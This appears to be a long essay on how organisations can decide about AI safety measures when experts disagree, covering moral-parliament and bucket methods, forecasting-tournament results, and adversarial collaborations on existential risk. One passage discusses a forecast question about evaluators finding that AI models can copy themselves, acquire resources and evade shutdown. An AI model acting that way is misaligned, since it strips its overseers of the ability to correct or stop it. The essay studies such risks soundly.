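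### A parliament of views

In *Moral uncertainty*, Bostrom (2009) suggested a way to share authority as well as money. A person who is unsure which moral theory is right imagines a parliament to which each theory sends delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what the parliament decides. Even a small group of delegates can win on the issues most important to their theory by trading away their votes on others.

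In an ordinary parliament, a bloc with 51% of the votes doesn't need to bargain. Bostrom therefore has the delegates believe that a lottery will settle each vote, so that an option with 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of winning. This gives a majority a reason to make concessions to keep options it finds alarming out of the draw. In fact, the option with the most votes always wins, so the person never has to act on an unlucky draw.

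*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) illustrates the idea with Kira, who is choosing dinner. She has 40% credence in a theory that counts only human welfare and favours pork pie, and 30% in one that also counts pigs but not clams and favours linguine with clams. She has another 10% in a theory that counts all animals and favours lentil curry, and 20% in a ban on pork that permits the linguine or the curry. If Kira followed the theory she finds most likely, she would eat the pie. If she picked the dish most likely to be permissible, she would eat the linguine, which has a 50% chance of being permissible. Newberry and Ord expect her parliament to choose the curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it.

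An organization that copied this with real experts could not rely on the pretend lottery for long. Newberry and Ord acknowledge that real delegates would see through it, at least over time. The organization would have to hold a real lottery and sometimes act on a view with little support, or else give up the incentive to compromise.

It would also have to decide how many issues to negotiate at once. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe someone facing two moral choices, and their example works equally well for a legislature with two bills. Suppose the concerned side cares a great deal about a safeguard and only slightly about rules for small companies, while the sceptical side has the opposite priorities. With their numbers, tossing a coin for each bill gives each side an average of 0, while a deal in which each side gets its way on the bill it cares more about gives both sides 9. Kaczmarek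 and colleagues would bundle whatever the decision-maker can decide at one time, which seems sensible, although whoever controls the timetable would then influence the outcome.

### When the delegates disagree about facts

The parliament's inventors designed it for moral disagreement, and Coefficient Giving regards moral pluralism as the most compelling argument for diversification. If two people value different things, each has some claim to a share of common resources. It is much less obvious that a mistaken belief about AI entitles anyone to spend common resources acting on that belief. In the budget example, both sides measure good in the same units, so the funder could average their estimates. By that average, equal buckets produce 3.0 units of good when the funder could have had 5.0.

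Open Philanthropy's answer was that people may reject an unconventional conclusion because they distrust the method behind it, which puts explicit numbers on things nobody can measure. A funder that assigns that distrust a probability and calculates an expected value has already used the method in dispute. Many sceptics about AI risk make this complaint. It is a good reason to keep a share of the budget out of the expected-value calculation, but it doesn't determine how large the share should be.

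Factual views can also turn out to be wrong, so fixed shares look hard to defend over a long period. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) studied two players with different beliefs who build a machine to act for them both. He proved that if the machine's policy can't be improved for one player without harming the other, the policy must shift priority over time towards the player whose beliefs better predict what the machine observes. Suppose the two sides start with equal weights, and then an incident occurs that the concerned side had thought 60% likely and the sceptical side 20% likely. The weights become three to one, so an organization using proportional buckets would now put 75% of the budget into safety.

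Both sides may accept such a scheme in advance, since each expects to be the better predictor. That makes the scheme partly a bet. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No‐Betting‐Pareto Dominance*, explain why people's agreement to a bet is only a weak reason to favor it. People can trade because their tastes differ without anyone being mistaken, but when they trade because their beliefs are incompatible, at least one of them may well be wrong. Under the paper's criterion, a deal is an improvement only if everyone prefers it and some single belief, if they all held it, would justify that preference for everyone.

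Suppose the concerned side puts the chance of a serious incident by 2030 at 80% and the sceptical side puts it at 10%. They agree that $20 million will move to the safety bucket if the incident happens and to the health bucket if it doesn't. The concerned side expects to gain $12 million and the sceptical side $16 million, although the total budget hasn't changed. If both sides used the same probability, at least one of them would not expect to gain, so the deal fails the test.

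Both sides could accept a different kind of deal. Open Philanthropy imagined giving its long-term bucket more money if the risk of civilizational collapse proved to be above one level, and its near-term bucket more if the risk proved to be below another. Suppose $20 million moves from health to safety if there is an incident, $25 million moves from safety to health if there isn't, and safety money does ten times as much good after an incident. Both sides gain even if they agree that the chance of an incident is 50%. The health bucket gets $2.5 million more on average, and the safety bucket gives up money only when that money would do less good.

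### What separate buckets waste

Buckets that never trade can leave both sides worse off than necessary. Sempere (2023), in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, points out that fixed annual budgets ignore changes in what money can buy. For example, another $1 million might fund one good safety project or save 300 lives this year, but fund three such projects or save 200 lives next year. If the safety bucket gives the health bucket $1 million this year and gets it back next year, the funder gains two more safety projects and saves 100 more lives.

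Splitting a budget can waste all of it when the sides work against each other. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a donor, Jane, who is torn between a theory that favours creating happy people and one that condemns creating anyone. If she splits her savings between a fertility programme and a contraception programme, the two cancel out. Both theories consider malaria nets a worthwhile but inferior use of the money. Under Nash bargaining, if the cancelled efforts are what happens when the theories fail to agree, all the money goes to nets. A funder would face the same problem if its concerned bucket paid for a campaign to make the safeguard compulsory and its sceptical bucket paid for a campaign against it.

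Dividing the budget into buckets can also leave out a project that is neither side's first choice. Suppose a unit spent on computer security at AI companies is worth 6 to the concerned side and 0.7 to the sceptical side. Neither side would fund it from its own bucket, because the concerned side gets 10 from safety research and the sceptical side gets 1 from health. Yet if both sides spent their whole buckets on security, the concerned side would get 6 instead of the 5.5 it gets when each side funds its first choice, and the sceptical side would get 0.7 instead of 0.53.

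Trades between buckets can fix all three cases, if someone looks for them and can enforce them. Sempere regards trading as a patch, because the exchange rate between safety and health would depend on things like how stubborn the negotiators were. He would rather the funder work out how much it values each kind of result and apply those values everywhere, though he admits that estimates for speculative causes are still rudimentary. His approach would be better for a funder with settled values. A funder that can't decide between the concerned and sceptical views would again have to choose how much weight to give each, and its whole budget would depend on that choice.

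### Decisions that can't be split

A laboratory can't split the decision to release a model in proportion to the weight of each view. For choices like this, Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest giving each view lottery tickets in proportion to its weight and letting the holders make deals before the draw. Suppose the concerned side values withholding a model at 10 and releasing it at 0, the sceptical side has the reverse values, and both value a limited release to vetted users at 6. An even draw is worth 5 on average to each side, so both prefer the limited release.

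If there is no such middle option, the draw has to go ahead, and people disagree about whether that is acceptable. In one of the paper's examples, a person gives a 10% chance to a theory that requires pushing a man in front of a runaway trolley to save two others, and 90% to a theory that forbids it. One of the three philosophers finds a 10% chance of pushing him plausible, and another finds it "wildly unattractive". The three also offer a version without the draw, in which the person takes whichever option had the best chance of winning. This avoids the gamble, but in a yes-or-no choice the side with the larger share always wins.

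Lotteries are especially risky for decisions that nobody can reverse. If the concerned side holds half the tickets and five dangerous models come up for release, it has about a 3% chance of winning all five draws and stopping every release. With 90% of the tickets, the chance is only 59%. Taking turns has the same weakness, because the sceptical side can release a model when its turn comes. Both methods work better for choices that recur and can be undone, such as which systems a regulator inspects each quarter.

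An organization could instead give the concerned side a veto over releases and let the sceptical side control more of the budget. This gives the concerned side the whole decision on any single release, and it may block every release if it gives up nothing by doing so. A limited number of vetoes, perhaps two a year, would encourage it to save them for the models it fears most, much as a small party in the parliament saves its votes. But someone would have to choose the number, and a laboratory could hold back its most dangerous release until it knew the concerned side had used its last veto.

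## Does accuracy on near-term questions show whom to trust on long-term risk?

Weighted pools, budget shares, lottery tickets and vetoes all require someone to decide how much say each side gets. Past accuracy would be a fair basis for that decision if people who are right about the next few years are also more likely to be right about 2100.

### The 2022 tournament

The best evidence on this question comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The organizers recruited 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). The 172 questions covered periods ranging from the next two years to the end of the century.

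Ezra Karger, who helped run the tournament, describes its four stages in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts. Next, the organizers merged the teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise again.

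The organizers paid prizes for explanations that teammates voted the most useful. For questions about years after 2030, they also rewarded participants for predicting each other's forecasts, a method called reciprocal scoring. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these final medians:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
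| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

A catastrophe means that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, and extinction includes any fall in the population below 5,000. Both groups put the risk of catastrophe by 2100 above the safeguard's 2% threshold, though the superforecasters' estimate was only just above it. The calculations below use the extinction figures because extinction is closer to what the safeguard is meant to prevent.

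Four months of discussion did little to change the forecasts. The AI experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. Karger warns that news during those months may have caused some of the change.

Neither the superforecasters nor the experts were a random sample. Three superforecasters told Karger they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks, and some very worried experts may have preferred to spend the time reducing those risks. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

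### How the near-term forecasts turned out

By September 2025, 38 of the questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

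The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. That is more than five times the accuracy gap between the groups, so on near-term questions an organization would have gained much more from using the median than from finding the best group.

However, extending the current trend worked about as well as the pooled forecast, partly because many questions were about slow changes or about unlikely events that did not happen. Someone who always predicts that nothing unusual will happen would get an excellent score on such questions until a catastrophe happened.

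The groups did differ on AI. The table shows the probabilities they gave to four results that AI systems later achieved: high scores on tests of mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and understanding of long texts (QuALITY), and gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' probability ÷ superforecasters' |
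|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average probability | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

The experts were less wrong than the superforecasters, but both groups would have done better by answering 50% every time. If we score each result as a yes-or-no question, the experts' average squared error was 0.58 and the superforecasters' was 0.82, compared with 0.25 for constant 50% answers.

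### Do the AI experts deserve more weight?

If an organization had given the two groups equal weight in 2022, their extinction estimates would have averaged 1.69%, and the organization would have refused the safeguard. To adopt it, the organization would have had to give the experts at least 62% of the weight.

Under Bayes' rule, the organization should multiply the experts' odds of being the better guide by the ratios in the table. If the four results were independent, the combined ratio would be about 65 and the experts would get 98% of the weight. But the results are closely related, because they all came from the same rapid improvement in language models. If they count as a single surprise, with a typical ratio of 2.8, the experts get 74% of the weight. The pooled risk is then 2.3%, and the organization adopts the safeguard.

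Weighting experts by their record on near-term questions assumes that someone who is better at predicting AI progress is also better at predicting whether AI will kill everyone. If the organization would weight the experts equally were that assumption false, it needs to be about 49% sure the assumption is true before the experts' record justifies the safeguard.

The climate questions are a reason to be less sure. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the experts had expected 0.60 million and the superforecasters 0.32 million. In both fields, the experts expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate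 technology. Two fields are too few to show whether the AI experts understood their field better or whether specialists just tend to expect a lot from the technology they study.

The experts' advantage on AI may also have disappeared since 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the eighth wave of LEAP, conducted from 20 April to 11 May 2026. That wave repeated a summer 2025 question about how important AI will be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which closed about half the gap between the two groups.

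The superforecasters now expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) slightly sooner than the experts do. The median member of each group gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median superforecaster expects it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters had expected advanced AI in 2060 and the experts in 2046. The order has reversed, but the definitions and many of the participants differ between the two surveys, so the exact size of the change means little.

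Both groups may still be too cautious. They forecast the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that AI could complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' was 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluator METR reported that Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

Expecting AGI sooner strengthens the case for the safeguard. After the 2022 tournament, some participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 on the assumption that AGI arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. The two groups still differed by a factor of six, so agreeing on timelines would not settle their dispute about danger. But weighting the groups equally now gives a risk of 3.5%, and the safeguard passes as long as the experts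 get more than 20% of the weight.

The LEAP experts' answers imply about a 60% chance of AGI by 2065 (75% of their 80%). Multiplying 60% by 3.5% gives a risk of 2.1%, just enough to justify adopting the safeguard. The estimate is rough because it combines medians from different panels and different definitions of AGI, but it shows that a change in expected timelines can alter the decision without anyone deciding which group to trust about catastrophe.

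### Why accuracy did not track views on catastrophe

The institute also divided the tournament's participants into four groups by short-run accuracy and compared their estimates of long-run risk. The most accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the others. The correlation between short-run accuracy and estimated risk was close to zero for every long-run risk the institute examined.

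The organizers had already found that the third of participants most worried about AI and the third least worried gave similar answers to most short-run questions. This explains the result more simply than the idea that forecasting skill has nothing to do with judging catastrophe. If both groups give an event a 60% chance, its outcome cannot favour either of them. Karger compares the problem to standing near the start of a curve that could be flat or exponential, since the two look much the same at first but end up far apart.

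In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that people strongly convinced of AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. They think this fits people who look for evidence to confirm their beliefs once there is little danger of being proved wrong. That may be true of some participants, but someone who honestly expects AI to become dangerous only when it surpasses humans would give the same pattern of answers. Sceptics also face little danger of being proved wrong about 2100.

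Another limitation is that the study used only 38 questions, so its scores contain a lot of luck. If luck accounted for three-quarters of the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and views on risk would appear as only 0.15. With 169 participants, that is about the smallest correlation that stands out from chance, so the study could easily have missed the relationship. More questions would make the scores more reliable, but they would help an organization choose between the two sides only if the sides disagreed about the answers.

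For now, overall accuracy on near-term questions is no reason to give anyone's estimates of catastrophe extra weight. An organization therefore has little reason to change the weights it started with, although one group may still be a better judge of catastrophe than the other. As Karger points out, the truth may also lie outside the range of both groups' estimates, in which case no set of weights would recover it.

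Experts who put the risk at 0.1% or 3% need to be able to tell small probabilities apart. This part of the skill is easier to test, because an organization can ask about events whose frequency is known. Karger tried this on the interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, by asking for the chance that an American will die from a bee or wasp sting. She first guessed less than one in a million. After hearing that the figure for lightning is about one in 300,000, she changed her guess to one in 70,000, close to the true figure of about one in 50,000. Questions like this could identify experts who handle small probabilities badly, though they would not show who understands AI.

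### Scoring forecasts that nobody can check

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to reward careful forecasts about distant dates such as 2100 without waiting for the outcome. It would pay forecasters according to how closely they predict the median forecast of a separate group of skilled forecasters. Forecasters who expect the other group to research the question properly can best predict its answer by doing the same.

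In one example, Anna, Bob and Charlie must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if all three give the same answer. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Whichever answer they settle on, nobody gains by changing theirs alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modelling, and expect anyone who does it to reach the same answer, their best choice is to do it too.

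In the fuller model, a forecaster cares about being right and about winning the prize. The best forecast is a weighted average:

forecast = (α × own estimate + π × expected average of the others) / (α + π)

Here α is how much the forecaster cares about the truth and π is the size of the prize. Karger and colleagues assume that everyone's information is unbiased, so forecasters expect the others' average to match their own estimate. Forecasters who disagree because of their worldviews know it won't. If a concerned expert believes the risk is 20%, expects the others to average 0.12%, and cares four times as much about the prize as about the truth, the expert's best answer is 4.1%. The 2022 tournament reduced this problem by asking people for their own forecasts separately from their predictions of others' forecasts.

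In one experiment, 1,284 people predicted things like the weather, oil prices and COVID-19 cases a few weeks ahead. Those rewarded for matching a panel of superforecasters, a method called reciprocal scoring, were about as accurate as those rewarded for matching the real outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than people who had no reward for accuracy. Reciprocal scoring did slightly worse on a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates. But the superforecasters were themselves competing for a prize based on the real outcomes, an incentive that no panel on AI extinction can have.

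Forecasters on a panel can also make the same mistake. In August 2020, Karger and colleagues asked two separate teams of strong forecasters to predict American deaths from COVID-19 and the effects of various policies. The teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. But their combined median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the reported total was just under 379,000. Their median forecast for 2021 was about 110,000 deaths, but the actual number had reached almost 317,000 by the end of September. Each forecaster's reward depended on the other team's median, so someone who correctly predicted many more deaths would have been penalized.

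In the 2022 tournament, the people who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. Among the top fifth of superforecasters on this measure, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088%, and among the top fifth of AI experts it was 0.24%. An organization that averaged only these two medians would get about 0.16% and reject the safeguard, while one that relied on the four AI results, also a reasonable measure of track record, would adopt it.

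The reciprocal scores are probably the weaker guide, because they measure how well people predict others' forecasts. Hadshar notes that superforecasters did better than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they may already have known. The top fifth of AI experts was also just five people. People strongly convinced of AI risk did overestimate how worried everyone else was about the long run, but everyone else could still be wrong about AI.

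### When a vote share looks like a probability

Predictions of a panel's judgement can also be easy to misread. In 2025 LEAP described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and asked what percentage of its panellists would say at the end of 2030 that each description best matched what had happened. The average expert predicted that 23% would choose rapid progress. The institute initially reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

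Readers objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Suppose one forecaster is certain that AI progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of the panel to call it rapid. Another sees a 23% chance of progress so dramatic that everyone on the panel will call it rapid, and otherwise expects nobody to. Both can answer 23%, though only the second thinks that most of the panel might choose rapid progress.

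One of the report's authors defended the original presentation by citing research on resolving questions through a panel's judgement. That research supports using a panel to settle a vague question, but not treating a share of the panel's votes as a probability. By early December 2025, the institute had changed the report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose rapid progress. The AGI question in the eighth wave avoided the problem by asking for the probability that more than half of the panel would agree.

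### What the 2030 questions can show

The tournament's next large set of questions resolves in 2030. Its topics include AI's arrival and economic effects, global temperatures, and the use of nuclear weapons. The results will show whether people who forecast well two or three years ahead also forecast well eight years ahead, and whether the best forecasters at that range are more worried about AI.

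One question, whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, could change the weights a great deal. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If an organization starts with equal weights, a yes would raise the experts' share to 90%, while a no would lower it only to about 48%. But a yes would matter mostly because it would change the estimates of risk. Under the estimates that participants gave for a world with AGI by 2070, the safeguard would pass even with equal weights.

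If no AI catastrophe happens by 2030, organizations will have learned almost nothing about whether the experts or the superforecasters are right about long-term risk. The experts gave a catastrophe by then a 0.35% chance and the superforecasters gave it 0.01%, so both expected none. An organization that started with equal weights on the two groups should then lower the experts' share from 50% to 49.9%.

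## Do evidence and argument bring the two sides together?

The two sides still disagreed widely after the Forecasting Research Institute gave them a good opportunity to reach agreement. In April and May 2023, it brought together 11 sceptical and 11 concerned participants for eight weeks. The sceptical group's final estimate was 0.12% and the concerned group's was 20%, the figures used in the safeguard example. Rosenberg and colleagues reported the results in 2024, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published a version in 2025.

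### Eight weeks of argument

The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the 2022 tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, and the organizers expected them to put the risk above 10%. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side to summarize each other's views and look for cruxes. Between calls, they argued on an online forum. The organizers also asked the sceptics to read essays by Karnofsky and others arguing for concern.

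In this project, "existential catastrophe" meant human extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population below a million, or its annual output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years.

| Risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 | Sceptics, start | Sceptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
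| Highest estimate | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

The sceptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell, so the group did not clearly move in either direction. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. But three of those six said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, a reason unrelated to the sceptics' arguments.

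Rosenberg and colleagues considered four hypotheses about why the gap persisted. The two sides might have misunderstood each other, expected different things to happen by 2030, expected different things in the longer run, or disagreed about matters well beyond AI.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main reason the two sides still disagree. In a final survey, participants listed the best arguments for each side, and the lists mostly matched. The concerned participants knew that the sceptics thought extinction would require many unlikely steps and that killing everyone would be very hard. The sceptics knew that the concerned side thought nobody had worked out how to make advanced AI reliably pursue the goals people intend, and that competition would make companies careless. However, a reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' account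 of the concerned case left out that side's first argument, that humanity's survival requires many things to go right.

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31, so the concerned side had less time to absorb the opposing case. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of the concerned participants, and people from outside that network might have argued differently. The project had only 22 participants, all chosen because they disagreed strongly, so it can't show whether argument persuades people with less settled views.

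### What would change their minds by 2030

Participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would narrow the gap between the two sides. One of the best was whether METR or a similar evaluator would conclude that leading AI models could plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside a test. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with a typical pair of opponents, whom they call Blake and Yael.

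| | Blake's risk estimate | Yael's risk estimate | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If an evaluator finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If no evaluator does | 0.20% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%. With the institute's compromise of 22.2%, the expected gap between them once the question is answered is 21.7 points, about 1 point smaller than it is now. Answering the question should remove about 5% of their disagreement on the institute's logarithmic measure.

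Even this small improvement depends on whose probabilities are right. On average, the gap should shrink by 1.8 points under Blake's probabilities and stay the same under Yael's.

The answers would rarely have changed a decision about the safeguard. The median sceptic would have raised their estimate from 0.1% to 1% after the METR finding. They would have raised it to 1.3% if AI had caused two escalating disasters, the first killing at least 10,000 people or doing $1 billion of damage and the second at least ten times worse. No single positive answer to the 37 questions participants considered would have brought the median sceptic up to the 2% threshold. Only one would have brought the median concerned participant down to it, a theoretical solution to the problem of controlling AI's goals that most people who had studied it carefully thought should work.

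If the METR finding and the two disasters were independent pieces of evidence, together they would raise the median sceptic's estimate from 0.1% to about 12%. They overlap, so the real figure would be lower, but a series of alarming results could still persuade sceptics to buy the safeguard even though no single result would.

Each side also paid most attention to its own experts. Of the questions resolving by 2030, the most informative for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would come to put the risk at 5% or more. For the concerned side, it was whether at least three of five named safety researchers would halve their estimates. If they did, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6%, but the median sceptic's would not change. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants mostly treated a change in experts' estimates as a sign of new evidence. That makes sense only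 if participants trust those experts to judge evidence well, and neither side trusted the other much to do so.

All these figures are people's predictions of their own reactions, which may be wrong. When the concerned participants had ten minutes to consider the two disasters, their median estimate of the risk if the disasters happened was 37%. When they had an hour, it was 17%, lower than their original estimate. They also expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, but some lowered them during the project because policymakers had begun to take notice.

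### Near agreement over a thousand years

The two sides agreed much more about AI's long-run effects. The median probability they gave to AI outperforming people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100 was 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned side. The institute then asked about a wider set of bad outcomes, in which AI causes extinction, the population falls by more than half, or people's average rating of their own lives falls below 4 out of 10.

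| When AI causes one of these outcomes | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time in the next thousand years | 30% | 40% |

Each figure is a separate median, so the columns don't add up exactly. The two groups differ mainly on timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. Sceptics thought that important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might choose not to deploy powerful AI widely.

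The totals of 30% and 40% are weak evidence of real agreement. Nobody has a record of forecasting over centuries, and a sceptic might give a fairly high number only because they have no idea what AI will be doing in 2700. The sceptics' 7.6% for this century is more useful. If the safeguard also halved these wider risks, the median sceptic should buy it as long as the average bad outcome cost more than about 26 units, roughly a quarter of the cost of an existential catastrophe. An organization that asked only about existential catastrophe would miss this reason for the two sides to support the same policy.

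### Different starting points

Both sides accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claims were extraordinary. The sceptics thought it extraordinary to claim that humanity, having survived for hundreds of thousands of years, would die out within a few decades. The concerned side thought the extraordinary claim was that people would remain safe alongside something more intelligent than themselves, since humans had driven many large mammals to extinction.

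A participant called Teshi thought that the two sides also combined probabilities differently, with sceptics listing what must go wrong for humanity to die out and concerned participants listing what must go right for it to survive. Suppose five things each have an independent 20% chance of going wrong. If a catastrophe requires all five to go wrong, its probability is 0.2⁵, or 0.03%. If any one of them is enough, its probability is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Two forecasters could therefore agree on all five probabilities and still give estimates of the risk of catastrophe that differ by a factor of about 2,000. This is the argument that the sceptics left out of their summary of the concerned case.

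Rosenberg and colleagues describe these differences as worldview disagreements. They note that the concerned side gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments could predict the future. Two readers of the institute's summary questioned this interpretation. One said we would need to know whether the concerned participants also trusted long arguments on other subjects. If they didn't, they might be making an exception for an idea they were attached to. The other suggested that anyone who predicts a break with history has to offer a theory, whatever kind of argument they usually prefer.

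The project tested neither possibility, so the case for a general difference in outlook is suggestive at best. Whatever the reason, an organization faces much the same practical problem, because the two sides disagree about how much a theoretical argument should count when there is little direct evidence.

### Evidence that each side can explain

A similar problem arose at a July 2025 workshop on a narrower dispute, over what will happen as AI does more of the work of AI research. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, invited AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts from companies, government, academia and civil society. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants often talked past each other because they had different models of progress in mind.

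| Model | What happens as AI does more of the research |
|---|---|
| Explosion | Faster research removes each obstacle, and AI eventually does all the work and becomes far more capable than people |
| Fizzle | AI does more and more of the work, but each improvement yields too little to keep progress accelerating |
| Amdahl's law | AI speeds up some tasks, but progress still has to wait for the tasks that only people can do |
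| Expanding pie | AI takes over existing tasks, but further progress keeps requiring new kinds of human work |

Amdahl's law comes from computing, where it describes how the slowest part of a process limits the whole:

overall speed-up = 1 / (share of work people do + share AI does / AI's speed-up)

If AI does half the work ten times as fast as people did, research becomes 1.8 times as fast. The speedup can't reach 2 while people still do the other half at the old speed, however fast AI gets. In the explosion model, the human share keeps shrinking and the limit disappears. In all four models, AI can take on more of the work at first, so the growing use of AI inside the companies doesn't show which model is right.

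Toner and colleagues found that participants with strong views mostly expected either rapid progress to very advanced AI or slower progress that levels off. Each group could argue that evidence against its view was only temporary. For example, someone who expected slow progress could cite leading models' trouble operating a mouse and keyboard as a sign of limited general intelligence. Someone who expected fast progress could reply that the models only needed better software tools and would soon catch up.

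The same thing happened in reverse. Someone who expected fast progress could point to the growing share of research tasks that AI can do. A person who expected slow progress could reply that these tasks were unusually easy to describe and check, so automating them would only get researchers sooner to the tasks AI can't do.

Both replies are reasonable, but forecasters can keep making them indefinitely if they never say when the obstacle should disappear or start to matter. Suppose someone is 50% sure that progress will stall, and thinks that a stall, if it happens, is equally likely to begin in any of the next ten years. Three years without a stall should lower their confidence only to 41%. If they had instead been 90% sure that any stall would begin within three years, their confidence should fall to 9%. An organization can therefore learn much more from the same events if it gets both sides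 to commit to dates.

The participants did broadly agree that a runaway acceleration is possible and that people should prepare for it now. They also wanted better data, including on the length and messiness of the tasks AI can complete, and on how far companies' internal models are ahead of the ones they release. If researchers kept having to take on new kinds of work, for example, that would support the expanding pie model.

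### Do the two sides want different things?

If the two sides had different values, better evidence might never bring them together. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the source of the split in interviews from the *Lex Fridman Podcast*. They used language models to break guests' arguments into premises and to compare optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones. In about 7,500 pairs, the two conclusions contradicted each other. They then used the models to look for the root disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled everything else.

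| Kind of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| What will happen | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| What is true now | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| What is desirable | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The rest of the disagreement comes from differing definitions. Yann LeCun thinks the risks are manageable, while Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of superintelligent AI. Both consider extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

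The study covers only what people said to one interviewer, and speakers often leave their values unstated. The models had to infer 42.5% of the premises about what is desirable, and they may have missed others. Two human coders checked arguments from a sample of thirty speakers, but the classification still relies heavily on the models. Even so, Rosenberg and colleagues used a completely different method and found that their participants also argued mostly about what AI would do and how society would respond.

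Koçak and colleagues conclude that research and critical tests can narrow disagreements about causes. The CSET workshop suggests this may take a long time. Whether AI research will hit a wall is a question about causes, with no moral element, but people may not be able to answer it until AI has either hit the wall or passed the point where one was predicted.

### Could a consensus still form in time?

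The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra is more hopeful, although she is deeply worried about existential risk. *Science and speculation* (Cotra, 2026) compares science to a court, which ignores some good evidence so that people with different starting beliefs can agree on the rest. This makes science slow. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much the planet would warm from carbon dioxide emissions, roughly eighty years before scientists reached even a rough consensus.

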